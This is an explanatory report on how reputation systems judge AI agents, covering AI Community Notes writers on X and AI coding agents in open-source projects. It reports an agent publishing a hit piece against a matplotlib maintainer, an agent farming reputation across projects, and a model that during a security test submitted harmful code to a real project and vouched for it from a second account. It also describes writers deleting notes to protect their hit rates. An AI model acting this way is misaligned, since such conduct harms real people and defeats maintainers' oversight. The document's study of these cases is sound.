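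The regular posting rhythm of the 15.3 per cent is good evidence that they are automated, though their owners may still have told them what to write about. How much humans contributed to the other authors' posts is unknown, and the figure of 54.8 per cent is best read as the share of authors for whom the method could not rule out human influence. This makes karma a less reliable record of an agent's behaviour, since a person may have dictated last week's posts while the agent writes this week's by itself.

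### Cooperation at an outsider's expense

The laboratory experiments were run under conditions that a real deployment may not meet. The experimenters gave the agents their goal, and every agent kept the same name and configuration throughout. Outside the laboratory, an operator can change an agent's name and configuration. Even under the laboratory conditions, the results have another limit, which is that the donation game includes only the players, so whatever helps them counts as good.

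Suppose each gift also does 6 units of damage to someone outside the game. The giver still loses 1 unit and the receiver still gains 5, so the pair gains 4 but the world as a whole loses 2. The players' payoffs haven't changed, so the threshold for γ is still 0.2 and the same gossip would sustain the same giving. An agent that refused to give in order to spare the outsider would keep 1 unit today, but its partner would then criticise it on the log and others would stop helping it. A more effective reputation system would therefore lead the group to do more damage.

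In price-fixing, each seller agrees not to win sales by undercutting the others if they do the same, and customers pay higher prices. If the sellers' agents kept a log about one another, any agent that cut its prices would get a bad reputation. The market experiment came out well for buyers because the buyers wrote the reviews. If the sellers had reviewed each other instead, the same models with the same goal would have had no reason to praise high quality and might have learned to praise high prices.

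## AI fact-checkers rated by volunteers on X

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, lets people judge AI agents on a live platform, much as buyers judged sellers in the laboratory market. Volunteers write short notes with sources on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. AI agents have written notes alongside people since September 2025. The volunteer raters are the community that judges these agents, and they act for the far larger number of people who read the posts.

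### How an AI writer gains and loses its place

X promised in its launch guide that AI writers "can gain and lose capabilities over time", as BetaNews reported in *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how this worked in June 2026 and present the programme's largest AI writer. They belong to the team that runs the programme.

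An operator first registers an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and doesn't already belong to a Community Notes contributor. The AI then drafts notes that no volunteer rates, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and an automatic classifier must find at least 98 per cent free of harassment and abuse. The last check uses a small language model that X trained on volunteers' past ratings to predict whether people will find a note relevant and free of opinion. At least 30 per cent of the drafts must score above the 20th percentile of notes that raters found helpful, and no more than 30 per cent may score below the 5th percentile. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes and only five failed the last check. The rest either stopped before reaching 50 drafts or passed but never published.

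Volunteers see a label on each AI note and rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can get the status "helpful" and be displayed, and about five before it can get "not helpful". Most notes get neither and stay at "needs more ratings".

AI accounts are allowed to write notes but not rate them, according to the news site Indicator. X's developer documentation lists functions for finding posts, testing drafts and submitting notes, but none for rating them. The AI writers therefore can't praise one another the way the colluders did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, unless an operator also secretly runs volunteer accounts.

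An AI writer's record is its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

The hit rate sets how many notes a writer may submit. The two-week version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing obscure posts.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

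A writer with 22 helpful and 2 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 20 per cent (22 minus 2) and may submit 500 notes a day. With 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes, the rate is 10 per cent and the limit falls to 50 a day. Recent rejections can cut the limit further, to five a day if volunteers reject three of the last five notes that reached a verdict, and to two a day if they reject eight of the last ten.

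A good record also gives a writer earlier access to more posts. X sorts posts into four feeds according to how many users have asked for a note or shown doubt in other ways, such as asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. New writers get only the smallest feed, which has about 430 posts a day, half of them more than ten hours old. The largest has about 24,000 posts a day, half of them less than three hours old. To use it, a writer needs a hit rate of at least 5 per cent, a rejection rate of at most 10 per cent, and at least 100 more helpful than unhelpful notes in the past 90 days.

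The writer puts down no deposit, but it can lose its quota and its access. These are a relational stake because they are worth nothing on any other network. The stake is weak for a writer with a low quota, since an operator limited to two notes a day could open a new account, submit 50 drafts and start again at ten notes a day. A successful writer has more to lose, because a new account would need at least 100 helpful notes to get back into the largest feed. Miller and colleagues point out that an operator may run several accounts and that a writer may change over time, so an account's record may not describe its current configuration.

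A writer can protect its record by deleting notes before they are rejected. A rejected note lowers the numerator of the hit rate by one, while a deleted note counts only in the denominator. If the writer with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes had deleted those five before they were judged unhelpful, its hit rate would be 15 per cent and its quota would be 200 instead of 50. The largest AI writer checks its ratings every minute and deletes some notes after only three ratings. Deletion saves volunteers' time, but it also means that a writer with a low rejection rate may still propose many bad notes.

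### The bridging score

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out the core of the scoring method. Ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The model predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The constant μ is raters' general tendency to approve, and i_u measures how generous this rater is compared with others. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of the note's approval that shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score. In Indicator's analysis, only notes scoring above 0.4 went on display. This scoring method, called bridging-based rating, rewards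 approval from people who usually disagree with one another.

Software fits all the numbers together so that the predictions match past ratings as closely as possible. The resulting scale closely follows political leaning, although nobody labels the raters as left or right.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and f_u is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. Each of two notes has 100 ratings, 80 from the left and 20 from the right. Everyone on the left finds note A helpful and everyone on the right finds it unhelpful, so the model has to satisfy

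left: 1 = 0.2 + i_n − f_n

right: 0 = 0.2 + i_n + f_n

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.3, so f_n = −0.5. On each side, 70 per cent of raters mark Note B "helpful" and the rest mark it "not helpful". Its average is 0.7 on both sides, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5.

| | Left approval | Right approval | All raters | Score i_n | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.3 | No |
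| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 | Yes |

Note A would win a vote, but most of its support comes from the side that happened to turn up in larger numbers.

The number of ratings also affects a note's score. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the method pulls every score towards zero with a fixed pressure, which a few ratings can't overcome. If that pressure weighs as much as five ratings, a note that would otherwise score 0.5 gets 0.5 × n/(n + 5) after n ratings, which is 0.33 after ten ratings and 0.4 after 20.

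Bridging makes it harder, but not impossible, for one camp to vote a note up or down. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) described a note that earned helpful status about three hours after it appeared. The poster then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day it had lost that status. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign worked. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) trace part of this weakness to the model, which gives careful and careless raters equal influence on a note's score after adjusting for viewpoint.

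### Whether AI writers do better than people

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the US think tank R Street, covers the most notes. It includes all 423,915 in X's data from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and they used 108,169 ratings to compare these with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. The human notes had a higher raw display rate than the AI notes.

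| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street: all notes on all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker: notes on posts their writer chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: only ratings from people who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The choice of posts explains much of the disagreement. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post, including cryptocurrency spam and posts they consider accurate. In Li and Bakker's sample, where everyone wrote on flagged posts, people's display rate was twice as high as in R Street's data. Much of the gap in R Street's data is therefore probably due to easier posts rather than better notes.

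Li and Bakker's raw figures have the opposite bias. At that time AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI note. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and having fewer ratings lowered the AI notes' scores by pulling them towards zero. Li and Bakker corrected for this by recalculating the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. That difference is statistically significant, but the difference in display rates in the bottom row of the table isn't. Among people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71 per cent gave them the same rating, 15.8 per cent preferred the AI note and 13.2 per cent the human one.

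The advantage also varies across the political spectrum. In a model of individual ratings, AI notes scored about 0.1 higher than human notes on a 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Because the system rewards agreement between the two sides, the small gain on the right matters more than the average gain.

R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated helpful among those that reached any verdict. It was 88.8 per cent for AI notes and 68.5 per cent for human ones. R Street treats this rate as a measure of quality, and projects that about 6,200 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would have been displayed if enough volunteers had rated them. That projection is too optimistic, because volunteers can skip notes they don't find helpful, as Miller and colleagues point out, so a shortage of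 ratings can reflect mild disapproval. The rate also leaves out notes that a separate filter held back because their early support came mainly from one side.

By June 2026 the timing had come to favour AI writers. Miller and colleagues report on the Community Writer, an AI system from their own company, SpaceXAI. It was first 60 per cent of the time on posts where someone else also proposed a note, excluding the notes it deleted. It wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those displayed, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as everyone else's, though they received only 22 per cent of the ratings. These figures don't control for the choice of posts either. Together, the studies support a modest claim that AI notes are at least as acceptable to raters as human notes on the same flagged posts, and a much stronger claim about AI writers' speed and volume.

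### Training a model on the community's ratings

Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 using the volunteers' ratings to train the models that write notes, as well as to decide which notes X displays. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. Ordinary training on human preferences often relies on a small group of people who choose between pairs of answers. In the proposal, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict how different types of rater would respond to a draft. Software uses these predictions to calculate an expected i_n, and training makes the note-writing model more likely to produce drafts with a high expected i_n.

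With the numbers from the earlier example, a draft that the reward model predicts will average 0.9 on the left and 0.3 on the right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A draft predicted to average 0.75 on both sides gets 0.55, so training favours it even though the left likes it less. Li and colleagues warned that a writer trained on this score alone would settle into a bland, inoffensive style, and they suggested extra rewards for novelty. They also feared "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade people on both sides without being true.

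SpaceXAI has since tried something close to this. The Community Writer uses two models, a general version of Grok and CN Grok, which SpaceXAI trained further on what people had previously found helpful. Another Grok model, also trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether a draft will succeed and blocks the weak ones. Miller and colleagues don't describe the reward, and they evaluated the system only as a whole, so their figures don't show how much the training added. Other developers can't easily repeat the experiment, because X prohibits the use of its content or developer tools to train a foundation or frontier model.

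*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, in which a model learns from pairs of papers and their citations. Citations come from a community, but unlike Community Notes scores, they don't distinguish approval within one school of thought from approval across several.

X has also tried giving volunteers' comments directly to the model. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to early May. Notes generally improved with revision, most of all after suggestions that challenged the main claim. Yet collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone. De and colleagues attribute much of this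 to a lack of raters. Most of the collaborative notes were on posts that had no other note.

### Operators and filters, not worried agents

Of the three routes by which a record can affect an agent's conduct, only the operator route and selection have clear evidence here. The notes from Li and Bakker's system did well even though the model never received ratings or verdicts and so could not reason about its standing. The Community Writer does use its record as information. One of its filters compares each draft with the latest 100 successes and 100 failures and rejects drafts that repeat a known mistake. But nothing in the design gives the model a goal that a smaller quota would hinder.

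Operators do respond when their AI writers perform poorly. R Street recounts that Nathan Young, who ran the writer behind *World's First AI Community Note*, found that its first version produced too many mediocre or bad notes and added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. The operators' stake is unusual because, according to Indicator, they are mostly hobbyists and researchers. If their writers did badly, they would lose influence or data for a study, and perhaps some esteem, but hardly any income.

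Selection accounts for most of the visible effect, and it applies to single notes as well as whole writers. Over four weeks in June, the Community Writer received 682,889 posts from the largest feed. A filter kept 116,649 of them, the models drafted notes for 76,787, and the system submitted notes on 8,981 after further filtering. Volunteers' ratings led to notes being displayed on 946. The quota then lets successful writers submit more notes.

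### Broad approval and accuracy

The best evidence that approval follows accuracy comes from notes that people wrote. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that medical professionals judged 98 per cent of a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and it cites research in which notes agreed with professional fact-checkers far more often than not. But the vaccine study dates from 2024, before any AI wrote notes, and it covers a subject with many authoritative sources. An AI writer that has learned from thousands of ratings what raters like could weaken the link between approval and accuracy.

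R Street, Li and Bakker, and Miller and colleagues all measure success by ratings, so they can't settle whether this has happened. Li and Bakker do have some indirect evidence. Their AI notes cited sources with somewhat better records for factual reporting than human notes did, and raters more often praised their sourcing and neutral language. But when raters found fault, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0 and 22.6 per cent, a difference well within chance). These figures don't include errors that no rater noticed.

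Raters most often complain that an AI note is unnecessary. In R Street's data, 50.6 per cent of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes gave this reason, compared with 42.4 per cent for human notes. One note correctly identified the origin of a meme character under a post that was only a joke. Volunteers catch this kind of mistake well because they can see without research that a joke needs no correction.

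The ratings also come too late to stop some errors from spreading. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed AI note that falsely dated MSNBC's footage of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The note never earned approval, but contributors could see it while it awaited ratings. Screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared. The AI writer's record shows this as one unsuccessful note among many.

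### Posts on which raters disagree

Because the quota depends on the hit rate, a writer loses quota by attempting posts on which the two sides are unlikely to agree. Suppose a writer with a hit rate of 20 per cent moves a third of its notes to bitterly disputed posts, where as many fail as succeed. Its overall hit rate falls to 13.3 per cent, and its quota falls from 500 notes a day to 150. The formula does not account for how many people saw the posts or how much harm a false claim could do.

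R Street's figures seem to show the opposite, since X displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes on political subjects and only 5.7 per cent of human ones. R Street concludes that AI writers can extend corrections to contested topics. However, the comparison covers only the political posts that AI and human writers each chose to write about, and notes on political subjects aren't necessarily divisive. For example, both parties can accept a correction to the date on a photograph of a minister.

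The design of the Community Writer gives more reason for concern. Its first filter learned to predict which posts would end up with a helpful note, so its training data did not distinguish posts that split the raters from posts that needed no correction. The largest feed included 73.4 per cent of the posts on which a person's note was rated helpful, and 55.8 per cent remained after the filter. The filter therefore dropped about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which broad agreement turned out to be possible. Nobody has measured how many important false posts it dropped on which raters could not agree.

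People cover some of what AI writers avoid. Among posts with a displayed note, 30 per cent had no AI proposal, and Miller and colleagues find that human notes often do well on subjects that move fast or need nuance. But the bridging score also holds back human notes on divisive posts, so people can't cover everything that AI writers avoid.

### What happens to the volunteers

The AI share of displayed notes grew quickly, from 11 per cent in December 2025 to about 18 per cent in early January, according to Indicator. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of displayed notes, and by June the Community Writer alone accounted for more than half. The company that employs the team responsible for the rules therefore also supplies most of the displayed notes, although its writer is subject to the same checks and quotas as any other.

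Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work. The number of notes that earn helpful status each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026, and 42 per cent of the posts displaying a note had only AI proposals. They infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. The 42 per cent figure could also arise if AI writers were first to reach posts that volunteers would otherwise have covered. The totals are also consistent with a decline in human-written notes. If there were 100 displayed notes a day before and 186 after, and the Community Writer still wrote 52 per cent of them, everyone else wrote about 89.

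R Street found no such fall in the number of notes people proposed, which stayed between 54,000 and 70,000 a month up to March 2026, but AI writers were still a small part of the programme then. An earlier decline may have had a different cause, X's launch of Grok as a chatbot that users could ask directly. Indicator reported that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after the launch, though one of the studies it cites does not establish cause and effect, as its researchers caution.

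Indicator compared volunteers whose first note just passed the threshold of 0.4 with those whose first note fell just below it. Those who passed were 5 per cent more likely to write again. The effect is small, but it means fewer volunteers are likely to keep writing if AI notes take the posts on which success is easiest.

A loss of raters would do more damage than a loss of writers, since AI can replace the writers. Ratings are already scarce. Of the notes without a verdict in June, 54 per cent had fewer than ten ratings, and *Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that 91 per cent of posts with a proposed note never have one displayed. The Community Writer's filters and deletions reduce the rating work per successful note. R Street likewise counted 304 ratings for each displayed AI note and 908 for each human one. But every AI writer's record, and every model trained on the ratings, depends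 on volunteers who can stop at any time.

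## Coding agents in open-source projects

Volunteers also judge the work of AI agents in open-source software, where a bad decision can affect every program that depends on the code. Anyone may read and copy an open-source project's code, but only its maintainers can change the official version. An outsider proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and either merges into the code or closes. The community consists of the maintainers and the project's users, most of whom never look at the code and rely on the maintainers to review it.

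### How a contributor earns trust

Existing maintainers grant the right to merge, usually to people whose work they have reviewed for months or years. A good reputation helps contributors long before that. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, summarise earlier research in which the outcome of a pull request depended partly on the contributor's reputation and past dealings with the project. On GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, anyone can look up how old an account is and which projects have merged its work, but this record doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

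A GitHub record also has value outside the project. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" because recruiters use them to find and screen programmers. This value isn't a relational stake, since contributors can take it to any job interview. It gives people a reason to collect contributions to projects they don't use, and Neil, who maintains open-source projects, suspects that many people now use AI to do this.

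All these contributors use reviewers' time. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how effort used to filter contributions, because someone who had learned a project's customs and prepared a change by hand was usually serious about it. With AI, anyone can produce a pull request in seconds, but reviewing one takes as long as before. Suppose a project's maintainers can review 20 pull requests a week and receive 20 good ones. If 180 poor ones also arrive and nobody can tell them apart at first sight, the maintainers will reach only two of the good ones on average. A contributor's record helps maintainers choose what to read first, which gives contributors a reason to fake one.

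### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs, is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers accept new code only if a human who understands the change takes part. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw like most agents on Moltbook, submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission.

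On 11 February the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions, looked for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact.

The maintainers had reserved the task for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up, measured it and written it up so that a new programmer could learn from the task. This took longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the code no matter who wrote it.

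The agent's operator came forward anonymously after about six days. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software with hardly any supervision. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said they had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent "you should act more professional". A file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be nasty or leak private information.

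The account's activity fits the operator's story. Shambaugh found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and posted the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence of automation, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in that time. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI.

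Such estimates may remain the best available. The agent switched between models from several companies, and nobody has published its full logs. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the operator has deleted the virtual machine it ran on.

### Unequal stakes

If the attack was meant to get the code merged, it failed, but it did hurt Shambaugh's reputation. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Agents in the gossip games of Zhu and colleagues could compare an accusation with their own experience of the accused, but most readers of the blog had never dealt with Shambaugh.

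The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident with quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of reputation working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the site needed their trust.

The agent had no stake comparable to Shambaugh's. He has only one name, which future employers will search for, whereas the agent's anonymous operator could open another account. Nothing in the published instructions gave the agent a reason to value its place among maintainers. Everyone could see which account had posted the attack, so the detection rate q was 1, but this made no difference because the agent and its operator had so little to lose. Shambaugh also spent hours on his first reply, while the agent produced long posts faster than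 a person could have written them.

The agent's posts also complicate the reasoning route. In a second post, which Shambaugh quotes, the agent listed among its lessons that "Public records matter" and that research into a person's history can be a weapon. An agent that can work out how a record sways people may use that ability to protect its own reputation or to damage someone else's.

Going through the operator worked, but only late and because the operator chose to come forward. In the meantime the agent apologised, left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. It stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Shambaugh wants rules that would let others trace an agent to its operator, which is the identity binding that Chan and colleagues propose.

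### Kai Gritun and the xz backdoor

The security firm Socket reported a quieter case in the same month. A GitHub account named Kai Gritun, opened at the beginning of February, had submitted more than 100 pull requests to about 95 projects within two weeks, and roughly 20 of those projects had accepted code from it. Its profile did not identify it as an AI. The developer Nolan Lawson learned that it was one from an email in which it introduced itself as an autonomous agent and offered help.

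Socket called the pattern "reputation farming", meaning deliberately producing activity to look trustworthy. The contributions had passed human review and none was malicious, and Socket acknowledged that they improved the projects. The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so its operator may only have wanted customers. It is not known who the operator was or whether anyone planned to misuse the record. A human has already shown how such a record can be misused, so the case matters mainly because an agent built one so quickly.

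That precedent is the backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. An account under the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021. The following year, several other accounts, probably under the same control, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's overworked maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, after more than two years of mostly useful work, added a hidden way into users' computers to two releases in early 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it that March while investigating why remote logins took half a second longer than usual. Most systems had not yet installed the new versions. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

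Someone who did not earn a good record can still misuse it. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026), Chiang points out that the malicious releases of the Shai-Hulud worm, like those of xz, came from developer accounts that others already trusted. The worm spread by stealing developers' credentials. Changing an AI agent's configuration could have the same effect as stealing its credentials.

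### What twenty small fixes can buy

Counting every accepted contribution equally makes such a betrayal cheap to prepare. Suppose a project gives one point for each accepted change and grants the right to merge at 20 points. An agent can produce a small correction, such as a spelling fix, for 1 euro, and maintainers accept one in five, close to Kai Gritun's rate. The agent then needs 100 attempts, which cost 100 euros. If a backdoor is worth 10,000 euros to the operator, sacrificing the record to insert it earns a profit of 9,900 euros. As a sanction, the operator loses the record but can rebuild it for another 100 euros.

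The project could give a small correction only a twentieth of a point. The agent would then need 400 accepted corrections, at a cost of 2,000 euros, and the backdoor would still be profitable. To remove the profit, the project also has to keep checking the code of people it trusts. If these checks stop a share p of malicious changes, and the operator loses the record either way, the expected gain falls to (1 − p) × 10,000 euros. The attack stops being profitable once this gain is no more than the cost of the record.

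| Credit for a small correction | Accepted corrections needed | Cost of the record | Share that checks must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 | €100 | 99% |
| 0.05 points | 400 | €2,000 | 80% |

Small corrections also provide little information about honesty. If one contributor in a thousand is a patient attacker, and attackers fix spelling as well as anyone else, the chance that a given contributor is an attacker is still one in a thousand after 20 good corrections, or after 400. A project can distinguish attackers from honest contributors only by seeing how they act when cheating would benefit them, and it takes a risk whenever it gives a stranger that opportunity. Even then, an attacker may behave well for a long time, as Jia Tan did while holding real power over xz before abusing it.

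These figures don't include the attacker's time, which is considerable for a human. Jia Tan's operation took more than two years of skilled work on one project. Someone running agents could build track records in hundreds of projects at once and wait for one to grant merge rights. Chiang concludes that restrictions on newcomers reduce the volume of poor submissions but do little against attacks through trusted accounts, and that projects need more reviewers and tighter control of permissions to guard against those attacks.

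### Vouching by existing members

Mitchell Hashimoto, creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released a system called Vouch in February 2026. He argues that AI has removed the natural barrier that once let projects trust people by default. According to Willison (2026), people cannot contribute to a project that uses Vouch until an existing contributor vouches for them. Contributors can also block someone by denouncing them. The project keeps the names in a plain text file.

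Vouching makes a new identity harder to establish, because its holder has to win over a member. The 100 euros that bought a record in the example would not be enough if each newcomer also had to convince a maintainer in conversation, although agents may become good at that too. The protection depends on how careful the members are. According to Vouch's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, each project decides how people qualify and what consequences a vouch or denunciation has, so members aren't automatically responsible for the people they let in.

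A later incident shows why it matters who is allowed to vouch. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent submitted harmful code to a real project and vouched for it from a second account it controlled. The maintainer refused the code. The model's developer later examined the test in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and found that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

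In a Sybil attack, one controller uses several accounts to manufacture or destroy a reputation. Vouch would have given the second account no weight unless a member had already admitted it. But once one of the controller's accounts is admitted, it can vouch for the next, and projects would have to trace who admitted whom to remove them all.

Another developer, rosslazer, has started to combine the projects' lists. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes a program that collects the files from across GitHub and gives each person a score, with more weight for vouches from popular projects. The next step was to let projects use these scores to approve contributors automatically. This would spare honest contributors from proving themselves again in every project. It would also make standing in one community count everywhere, so an agent could seek out the most lenient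 popular project and use its vouch to enter the strict ones.

There is little evidence yet of whether Vouch reduces poor submissions or keeps attackers out.

### Limits, bans and disclosure rules

By February 2026, GitHub let projects restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off. Since June, projects have also been able to cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. In *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Moraes and Wolf (2026) present this cap as a way to make contributors choose their best work. An AI agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, so a careless agent uses up its operator's allowance. This is a mild way of holding operators responsible for their agents, and it doesn't require anyone to detect AI-written code.

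Moraes and Wolf quote maintainers who are pleased with the limits, including one from the AutoGPT project who says the team wants to review pull requests again, but they give no figures on the effect. The limits apply to each project separately, so they would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, with about one pull request per project. GitHub is exploring controls that work across projects.

In October GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts that have reached a certain age or had a certain number of pull requests merged in the project. These rules count every contribution equally, like the point system in the example. The danger is much smaller here because the reward is permission to submit more code for review, not to merge it.

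Some projects have instead stopped paying for contributions. The networking tool curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January. Chiang reports that more than 15 per cent of submissions described real flaws in earlier years, but less than 5 per cent did from 2025. Curl still accepts pull requests from anyone, since nobody has to read one until it has passed about 200 automatic checks. ESLint, which finds errors in JavaScript code, stopped paying contributors in the autumn (Gooding, 2026, *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*).

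Of 221 projects whose AI policies one website had collected by 20 November, 24 banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted them on conditions, such as disclosure or human review. Disclosure rules put honest contributors at a disadvantage wherever maintainers distrust AI work. Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's pull request because the contributor's website identified it as an AI agent. Kai Gritun had code merged by several projects without disclosing on its GitHub profile that it was an AI agent.

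### How the contributions fare

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests whose title or label showed that maintainers considered them "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786, from 1,074 authors. The monthly number was five or fewer for most of the period before autumn 2025, but reached 342 in May 2026, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July. GitHub's limits therefore had no visible effect in their first six weeks, though that is a short time to judge an optional feature.

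Maintainers or bots closed nearly all of these pull requests, and projects merged only 0.6 per cent. Half of those closed without a merge were closed within about six hours. The sample includes only work that maintainers had already called "slop", so the low merge rate doesn't measure the quality of AI contributions in general. The number of affected projects, 76, doesn't show how widespread the problem is either, since many projects may reject such work without using that word.

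Raskin and colleagues found that 13.9 per cent of the pull requests they studied disclosed the use of AI from the start, and another 1.6 per cent did so after a maintainer asked. These figures are weak evidence about disclosure rules, because some projects had none and good work with an honest disclosure would rarely have entered the sample. But they do suggest that maintainers cannot rely on disclosure to find the contributions they most want to avoid.

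Other maintainers have seen AI contributions improve. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI is involved in about 80 per cent of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. The early fixes were often plainly wrong, but over the past year they have become roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but it suggests that such a project would now lose a lot of useful work if it banned AI contributions.

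Some agents are openly hostile. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how engineers at the software company Datadog caught an agent's malicious contributions. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from inside and outside the firm, and it has its own security researchers and automatic detection. Most volunteer projects have neither, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes a maintainer of a smaller project who was "praying" not to become the next target.

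### The cost to honest newcomers

Newcomers have always suffered for the bad behaviour of people who can easily change their names, as the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model illustrate. GitHub acknowledges that its restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects which found that one-time contributors' merge rates had fallen relative to everyone else's. Maintainers may have become more suspicious of strangers, or strangers' contributions may have become worse, and probably both happened.

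Maintainers' reasons for rejecting "slop" suggest that they turn away some honest people. In 117 cases maintainers gave no reason except that the work looked AI-generated, and in 54 cases bots did the same. In another 82 cases maintainers pointed to the author's profile, for example a new account with several pull requests in a short time. One project's bot looks for new accounts that copy an unusual number of projects within a day. That rule might well have caught Kai Gritun, but it could also catch a student in the first week of a programming course.

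Only 4.1 per cent of the authors protested. Raskin and colleagues take this as some reassurance that the maintainers were usually right, but it is weak evidence, because a newcomer whose first attempt ends within six hours and without explanation may leave without protesting. Established contributors can answer suspicion by pointing to years of work, which they began with tasks like the one Shambaugh had set aside for a beginner.

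## A public reputation registry for agents on Ethereum

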